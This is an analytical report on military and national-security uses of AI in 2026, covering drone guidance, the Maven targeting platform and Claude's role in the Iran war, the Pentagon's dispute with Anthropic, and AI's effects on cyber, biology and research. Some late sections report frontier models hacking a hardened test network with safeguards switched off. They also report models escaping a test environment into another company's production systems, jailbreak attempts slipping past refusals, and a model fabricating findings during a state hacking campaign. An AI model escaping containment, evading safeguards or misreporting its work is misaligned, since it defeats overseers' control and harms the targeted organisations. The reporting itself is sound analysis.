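RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, reports 130 intermediate-range drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. That month, Russia lost more territory in Ukraine than it gained, for the first time in years, and RSIS credits the drones with tilting the war in Ukraine's favour. The timing is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to the drones rather than other events that spring.

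Hornet crews give AI only part of the credit for their results. For *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, Okunev spent several days with a crew whose unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. The unit's deputy commander for drones praised the Hornet's automatic guidance and low price. But he also listed better tactics, experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and quicker decisions, and said he would not attribute the improvement to one platform. A drone with a working satellite link needs AI less, and the Kyiv Independent reports that the campaign's early success was partly due to a Starlink terminal that Ukrainian troops fitted themselves.

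The campaign's scale is also disputed. Events in Ukraine, a sceptical newsletter, cites an analyst's estimate that strikes hit at most 1–5% of vehicles on key roads. If that is the risk per trip, the losses are serious, because a truck facing a 2% risk each time has only an even chance of surviving 34 trips. If it is the share of vehicles hit over a month, an army could probably absorb the losses.

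### Microphones, warships and lists of names

Specialised AI has also changed how Ukraine runs its air defences. Zvook is a network of microphones covering about 20,000 square kilometres, with software that distinguishes the sounds of drones, helicopters and cruise missiles. Each station costs around $500 and can detect a drone up to 4.8 kilometres away. A detection usually reaches Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, within 12 seconds. CSIS reports that only 1.6% of alarms are false, though that figure does not include threats the system misses. Ukrainian crews now keep many radars switched off until Zvook raises an alarm, so that Russian forces cannot find them by their emissions.

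Gupta and Reddie's main naval example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin whose name is the Chinese word for Aegis. Its makers built it to train models to detect and target radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A weapon that can distinguish a ship's radar from the rest of the ship could aim at the radar to blind the ship. Training such a detector requires suitable images and careful labelling, but far less compute than training a frontier model. The dataset is evidence of interest in such a weapon, but it doesn't show that one works, because a detector that does well on clear images may fail when mounted on a missile approaching through smoke and spray.

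Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as possible targets, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample and found about 90% of the identifications correct. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been misidentified. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its systems only help analysts. If the officers' account is right, Lavender's main effect was to supply names much faster than analysts could. The sample does not show that the strikes were more accurate or that they weakened Hamas more than slower targeting would have.

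There is less evidence about uncrewed combat aircraft. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) surveys military AI systems using public data up to 2024. It lists the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a stealthy American jet designed to accompany crewed fighters, as still in development. A more modest aircraft, the V-BAT reconnaissance drone, proved useful in Ukraine in 2024. It flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, using AI to work out its position without GPS, and located a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then struck with rockets. The manufacturer's engineers supported the flight, so it was closer to a demonstration than to routine use.

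### The case for ranking it first

Specialised military AI already affects who is killed in a major war, and it costs very little. Jajcay estimates that the materiel for one FPV drone sortie costs about $500, or about $1,160 per hit at his team's hit rate. If a $100 module raised that rate to 74%, the cost per hit would fall to about $810, including the module.

Specialised military AI is also hard to keep from rivals. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source vision software and run it on inexpensive chips, and Russia can do the same. According to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Russia takes available AI tools, tests them in combat and scales up what works.

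That is a good reason for every defence ministry to study this technology, but it also makes a lasting advantage unlikely. Ukrainian firms encrypt their guidance software, which makes it harder to copy than a drone's hardware, but Russia does not have to copy it if it can train its own. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA that he saw "rough parity" between the two sides.

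### Nets, puddles and Chinese motors

Terminal guidance solves the problem of jamming but leaves most others unsolved. Russian vehicles and positions now have nets, bar armour and padding, according to research by the British institute RUSI quoted in Unmanned Airspace. A net can stop even a drone that steers itself perfectly. Air defences are an even bigger obstacle for long-range drones, some of which navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. RUSI found that only about 10% reach their targets even when Russian defences are saturated or broken through, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

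The vision models also make mistakes. Volkov told CEPA that trees confuse them and that they sometimes mistake the glint of a puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to check what the software has locked on to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike the training data, as when a model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Russian crews have tried to exploit this weakness by painting black and white stripes on their trucks. The Hornet operators scoffed at the stripes, but they would have reason to do so even if the stripes worked.

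Production may limit these weapons more than software does. Ifri reports that Ukraine and Russia both depend on China for chips, magnets, motors and batteries, and that Ukraine's government can afford only about a third of what its arms industry could make. A supplier that can't stop an army from getting guidance software may still be able to withhold motors. Large numbers of expendable drones don't guarantee success either. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) uses simulated campaigns against weaker and equal opponents to challenge the assumption that they work everywhere.

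The AI also does only a small part of the job. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, reports that three to six people typically work on a single FPV strike. It says nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but it also calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous", so the threshold for full autonomy is evidently unclear. According to Ifri, the swarms that companies advertise are usually groups of three to eight drones. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder cautions that unmanned missions are not necessarily autonomous.

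### Where foundation models come in

Foundation models are entering war mainly through work that supports drones, such as transcribing intercepted speech, combining reports from many sensors and assigning drones to targets. This work involves language and many kinds of data, and much of it can run on larger computers away from the front. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two language models for command work, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT. By 2024, their developers had only demonstrated them.

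Specialised models still have the advantage on board drones. According to the Royal Australian Air Force, the Pentagon is backing defence-specific AI that can run at the front because general-purpose models do not meet battlefield requirements. Foundation models could take on more of this work as chips improve and developers shrink the models. A drone would need some of their breadth to interpret an order such as "find the fuel trucks, but leave the ambulances alone", but would gain little from it if it only had to follow a truck for the last few hundred metres of its flight.

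## What have foundation models changed inside armed forces?

In 2026 the American military used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, to help plan a major air campaign. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform that also contains specialised vision models and much ordinary data software. Maven was already fast before Claude was added, so its results in the war against Iran are only partial evidence of what foundation models can do.

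### From drone video to a planning platform

Project Maven began in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran it day to day, wanted software that would recognise objects in the footage. Google supplied some of the early technology but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

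Project Maven's first algorithms were so bad that analysts in Somalia stopped using them. Katrina Manson interviewed Cukor every week for a year for her book on Maven. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software examined each frame of video separately, so a label would flicker on and off as it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Sceptics began to change their minds when the software spotted a person hiding in some bushes whom no analyst had noticed, but Manson describes the technology as "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

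Palantir's main contribution was to put everything on one map, in the Maven Smart System. Staff had been consulting eight or nine systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024. That November, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks, and Claude became Maven's language model. By September 2026 every American combatant command used the platform, and staff were also using it for logistics, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

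### From raw intelligence to a proposed target

When a satellite photographs a missile launcher, a specialised vision model finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. Data software then places the launcher on a map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. This last step may save the most time. Cukor said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

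The language model works with the data collected in the earlier steps. An officer can ask in plain English what has moved near the launcher this week, and the model searches reports and past detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

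A recommendation algorithm then uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft and weapons that could hit the launcher. An officer chooses one and orders the strike. When Manson studied this cycle in 2023 and 2024, the Maven team had identified six points at which a person took part. Maven was replacing the person with a computer at three of these points and making the person a supervisor at another, but commanders still made the final decision.

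### What the figures from Iran count

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Discussions of military AI often cite two figures from the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury: 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Both figures changed as people repeated them.

Citing a Washington Post report of March 4, Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that on the war's first day Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to propose about 1,000 targets and rank them by priority. But the figure that Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gave a day later is for targets that American forces had hit. It does not show how many of these Claude had proposed, or how many were already on planners' prewar lists.

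The figure of 13,000 strikes was originally a count of targets. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated April 6, gives the number as "Targets Struck". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported the figure from his speech as 13,000 airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry cited that article for "13,000 total strikes".

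A count of targets can't be converted into a count of flights without more data, because a target may need several attacks and an aircraft may hit several targets on one flight. According to Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury*, the White House counted more than 10,200 air sorties in the whole campaign. Central Command had already counted more than 11,000 "combat flights" by day 29, so even the two flight counts must use different definitions.

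American forces struck an average of 342 targets a day (13,000 over 38 days). Totals in two earlier CENTCOM fact sheets, *The First 13 Days* (2026) and *The First 29 Days* (2026), imply that the rate fell steeply over the campaign. The daily rates are approximate because the totals are round numbers.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–13 | 5,000 | 417 |
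| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 313 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 |

### How much of the tempo was due to the language model?

The pace of strikes fell by more than three-quarters. If Claude had set it, it should have held up as staff grew used to working with the model. Iran presumably had fewer targets left worth hitting, and the United States had fewer weapons. Stanley later said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

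Manson's figures for Maven's capacity also suggest that the language model was not decisive. According to GZERO Media (2026), she puts that capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. If that is right, the older system could have handled the campaign's busiest day, and its capacity was about three times the daily average. The extra capacity may have given commanders a better choice of targets or freed staff for other work, but they did not need it to strike 13,000 targets.

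Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003. By that comparison, American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without the Maven Smart System or any language model. CSIS writes that 1,000 targets in a day was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, unless the CSIS figure refers to what a targeting staff of a given size can process.

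Maven's effect on staffing is much clearer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. But Claude was not yet available on classified networks when those exercises began, so vision models and data integration probably account for most of the improvement.

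Some evidence favours the language model. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Speed matters most against *dynamic* targets, which forces engage in real time. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

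Staff used the language tools heavily. Breaking Defense reports that daily use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion *tokens*, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, after a 45-fold increase. CSIS's figures imply roughly 80,000 users, which makes an average of 250,000 tokens each, as much as a civilian power user might use in a day of coding. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced.

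It isn't even certain which model to credit. CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language features. But in June Stanley told a federal court that US forces had used xAI's Grok to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days. Terrill (2026) explains in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley's statement supported the government's effort to end a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to emphasise Grok. His account also seems to conflict with that of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who has said that the Pentagon relied on a single model before its dispute with Anthropic.

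I think the language model probably saved staff time and helped with dynamic targets, while aircraft, munitions and years of earlier work on Maven accounted for most of the tempo. The evidence isn't strong enough to put a percentage on the model's contribution.

Faster targeting did not win the war either, and so far there is little sign that it achieved American aims in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that braved the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One can hardly blame targeting software for a war's strategy.

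### The January strategy and GenAI.mil

Before the war began, the Pentagon had decided to adopt new models faster. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it, he told officials to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

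Hegseth also gave seven projects six months to produce their first demonstrations:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, for managing battles and supporting decisions.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
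- **Project Grant** concerns deterrence.
- **GenAI.mil** gives staff access to commercial models.
- **Enterprise Agents** develops agents for office work.

The Pentagon missed the July deadline and had not reported the projects' status by mid-August, according to Kane and Chaudhry. On June 5, President Trump had signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again allows only a month to deploy new models. The memorandum also makes assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it doesn't assign responsibility for assurance to any office or provide money for it.

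GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth named it as a project, and it has spread furthest. It had recorded almost 1.7 million users by early July, about 57% of the workforce, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Two weeks earlier, Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, had reported that fewer than half of Pentagon employees were using AI and that the quality of their work with it was still in doubt. A tool's running total of users can easily exceed its number of regular users.

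*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said they could do as much work in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the model to an inbox. The estimate is one person's impression, but the complaint is what Ding's theory of diffusion would predict. Staff had a powerful model, but the systems around it had not yet changed to make use of it.

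### China, Iran and models that anyone can get

Much less is public about foundation models in China's armed forces. The best-known example is the command model ChatBIT. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built it on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In 2025 Reuters reported that China's military was requesting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in its tenders. Papers and tenders show interest and some spending, but they don't show that the models have improved planning in a Chinese headquarters. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no campaign like the one in Iran to judge from.

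RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China among the countries whose militaries have made AI integral to modernising their targeting. It does not distinguish foundation models from older algorithms in that role, and the older ones may well perform most of the AI targeting tasks, as they did in Maven.

Iran's side may have used Claude too. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used the model to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. This doesn't show that the attempt succeeded, but it suggests that an American advantage might lie in Maven's data sources and the aircraft that act on them. An adversary would find those much harder to reproduce, whereas it can get a capable model through an ordinary account or a download.

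### Errors, trust and testing

Kane and Chaudhry cite error rates from the HalluLens benchmark. Frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and invented information up to 94% of the time when asked about things that do not exist. These rates are poor estimates of the danger in late 2026. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so it tested much older models than those the Pentagon now uses. It also tests recall of training data, whereas Maven's users often ask about documents they have supplied. A commander would need to know how often current models misread intelligence reports, and no public measurement shows this.

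A model can also summarise its material correctly and still mislead people if the material is wrong. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence had not recorded that it was now a school. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a role, and officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI also blames people, though it thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking the target or planning the attack.

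*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, makes such errors harder to catch. Maven could make the problem worse by leaving less staff time for each target. A targeting cell of 2,000 people working around the clock would have roughly 48 hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets a day. A cell of 20 would have 29 minutes, or less than six at 5,000 targets a day. Much of the time Maven saves was clerical, and planners can check many targets in advance, but people who copied data by hand also had chances to notice mistakes. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which Manson interprets as closer to supervision than to checking every step.

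The Pentagon's testing methods do not suit these models. As Kane and Chaudhry explain, its older AI systems did one task and stayed the same, so testers could approve them once. A foundation model does many tasks, and each new version may fail in new ways. Under the 30-day rule, testers have less than a month to find out how. In May the Pentagon also raised the number of companies cleared to supply AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities.

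Two senators have proposed a bill that would make large AI contractors report stolen models within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that contractors would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These requirements would give the Pentagon better warning of problems but would not replace its own tests, and a contractor could release several new versions between certifications.

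### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. That ruled out Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company did not object to all military work. Manson reports that it even entered a Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, though the Pentagon did not select it.

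Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new terms, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's account in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hours later, Central Command still relied on it in the attack on Iran for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", in the words of a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

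On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, or by early September. Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven's work had moved months earlier. He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

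The episode shows that the Pentagon depended heavily on having a frontier model on its classified networks, but depended on Claude in particular for only months. Michael thinks relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any company may fall behind the frontier. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against one company's terms or failures, but not against a restriction they all demand or a weakness all their models share.

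Suppliers have limited control as well. Manson doubts that Anthropic could see everything the military did with Claude on classified networks, so the company may have been unable to verify that the Pentagon was keeping to Anthropic's limits. AFPI, a policy institute that filed a brief supporting the government, nevertheless argues that no company should have a "private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's defenders can reply that a buyer who dislikes a contract's terms can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon eventually did.

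The courts have split over whether the government could also punish the company. The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and in late August a federal judge in California called its actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on the other law, voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion. At the hearing, the two judges in the majority had raised concerns that apply equally to Grok and ChatGPT. One worried that the model was unpredictable, and the other called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

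On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the September ruling still stood and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude.

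## How do foundation models affect national power beyond the armed forces?

A foundation model can make a state more powerful by helping its scientists, companies or spies, even if its armed forces never use it. These effects are harder to observe than a drone strike, and much of the case for them concerns models that do not exist yet. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible effects into three groups: changes in force and deterrence, in the resources that states need, and in how well states understand their rivals.

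The four authors, who all work for OpenAI, interviewed senior American officials and scientists. OpenAI sells frontier models and gains if governments come to see such models as vital. This doesn't make the authors wrong, but it is a reason to notice that some of their most striking numbers are assumptions rather than measurements.

### Resources and secrets

Compute is the resource most closely tied to AI. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a state with ten times as much compute as its rival could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but they don't claim to know the answer. AI could also free states from older dependencies. Researchers now use it to look for alternatives to rare earth metals, much as Germany used the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia using nitrogen from the air, to reduce its need for natural saltpetre in explosives.

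Pruet and colleagues cite modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, or growth of about 26% a year. The forecast assumes that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, will arrive and will take only 2,500 times as much training compute as the largest models so far. Current use gives the forecast little support, since generative AI was saving 2.1% of American working hours in August 2026.

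AI could also shorten the time that states can keep secrets. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects online banking, and kept it secret for years before other researchers described it publicly. A capable model might rediscover such a secret by working out the mathematics or physics, without any theft. It might also infer what a cabinet discussed from how its members usually behave. But research inside a data centre is hard for outsiders to detect. States could therefore lose old secrets faster while finding it easier to hide new work.

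### A century of progress in ten years?

Missile submarines deter nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them all and destroy them first. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would reach the point it would otherwise have reached in 2130. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one deployed, the science of detecting it would be fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected it to face at retirement.

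Engineers have long worked on using AI to pick out the magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting these disturbances but need extreme cooling. Generative AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI might even slow science down, if better predictions let researchers keep flawed theories for longer.

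Even if AI makes certain tasks ten times faster, the effect on the whole project depends on how much of the work those tasks make up. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If 30% of the work goes ten times faster, for example, that part takes 3% of the project's original time and the rest still takes 70%, so the project goes 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37, times as fast.

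| Share of the work that goes ten times faster | Speed of the whole | Progress in ten years, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 14 years |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 18 years |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53 years |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 years |

The last row applies to the submarine example. If AI did 30% of the work instantly, the work as a whole would still go only 1.43 times as fast. In undersea sensing, AI might greatly speed up theory, simulation and signal processing, but teams would still have to make the materials, build the sensors and test them at sea, in different waters and against real submarines.

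The calculation treats research as a fixed list of tasks, which is too pessimistic if AI lets a team skip some sea trials or choose better ones. The 90% row would already alarm a navy, since it would bring the science of 2083 forward to 2040. But the discoveries would still have to be turned into a working network of sensors across an ocean, and submarine designers would have the same models to help them hide their boats.

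### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

Computer hacking has few of these physical bottlenecks, because a model can test an idea on a network within seconds. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network for testing models' hacking skills. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

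Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate account systems for the corporate, management and research divisions, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on its computers. Each model started on a connected machine, without any passwords for the network. AISI told it only to recover the scrambled password of the research division's administrator.

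*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 12 successes do not prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

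Besides running known attacks, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It fits one half of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, under which a model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

Real attackers would face obstacles that AISI left out. It switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody monitored the network or responded to intrusions. It also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could reach protected services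 without first breaking through the outer computers.

The absence of defenders may matter most, because GPT-6 Astra has become better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the rate rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

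Safeguards are a weaker obstacle for a determined state. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through. OpenAI also monitors risky accounts, so an attacker might not be able to keep trying.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent against about 30 companies and government bodies, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented some findings, so human operators had to check its work. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment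 and reached the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, using a previously unknown vulnerability.

Woodward and Rogoyski, writing before the Zero Energy results, thought that AI made it easier to exploit known weaknesses such as unpatched software but did not yet let attackers into well-maintained networks. Zero Energy weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because the models exploited a router mistake that the range's builders had missed. Their success also shows how useful they could be to defenders. At $168 a run, any ministry could afford to test its own networks this way, though fixing the flaws the model found may take much longer than 15 hours.

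Foundation models probably strengthen middling cyber powers more than leading ones. A state that already employs hundreds of elite hackers gains extra capacity, but one with very few could acquire skills it has never had. Both would still need to choose targets, avoid detection and use what they stole.

### Novices in the laboratory

Biology has more bottlenecks than hacking does. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

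Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. In growing cells, the easiest of the three, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 included both a small harm and a large benefit.

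The trial was too small to settle whether models helped participants finish. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which may be the most revealing result. A beginner can learn sterile technique more easily by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

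These results are evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot turned beginners into virologists. They don't show what late-2026 models can do, and the trial was easier than a real project because it supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each skill separately. It is even weaker evidence about states, which employ trained biologists. Experts may benefit more than novices did because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. For national power, the trial is mainly relevant to whether small groups could acquire a capability once largely confined to states.

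### When AI speeds up AI research

Faster AI research would matter more than faster research on sensors, because each improved model could help with other sciences and with building its successor. Models already do parts of AI research, such as generating and labeling training data for other models. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its own models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, then uses the results to strengthen those safeguards. The work on Zero Energy involved forming hypotheses, running experiments and repairing tools, which resembles much of an AI researcher's daily work.

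None of these examples measures how much faster the whole field is moving, and the calculation about bottlenecks applies here too. If models write code ten times faster but coding is only 30% of the work, research goes 1.37 times as fast. Much of the rest is experiments that need scarce chips and training runs that take a long time however fast the coding is. But AI research doesn't need slow physical tests such as sea trials, so a large share of it could eventually speed up.

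AI can make a state's research lead over a rival much more valuable even if the lead stays the same length in time. If the state's laboratories stay six months ahead while AI makes research in both countries 1.37 times as fast, the lead amounts to about eight months of progress at the old pace. If research becomes 5.3 times as fast, it amounts to more than two and a half years.

Pruet and colleagues explain why a sudden jump in capability could be dangerous. If more compute brings only gradual improvements, a state that is behind loses little by waiting, but if a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage, that state has a reason to sabotage or attack its rival's AI programme first. They illustrate such a jump with a logistics move that looks attractive but turns out badly ten decisions later. A military planner that can look eight decisions ahead would choose it, while one that can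 look twelve ahead would avoid it and could set similar traps for others.

They also describe an intermediate case, in which AI becomes extraordinary in a few areas and remains ordinary in others. The results from Zero Energy and the biology trial look more like this case than either extreme, although the biology trial tested much older models. A lead in AI might then be decisive in cyber operations but worth little in weapons that take years to build.

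### How scarce is compute?

Compute is the strongest reason to think an American lead could last. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They based the estimate on satellite images and public documents. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

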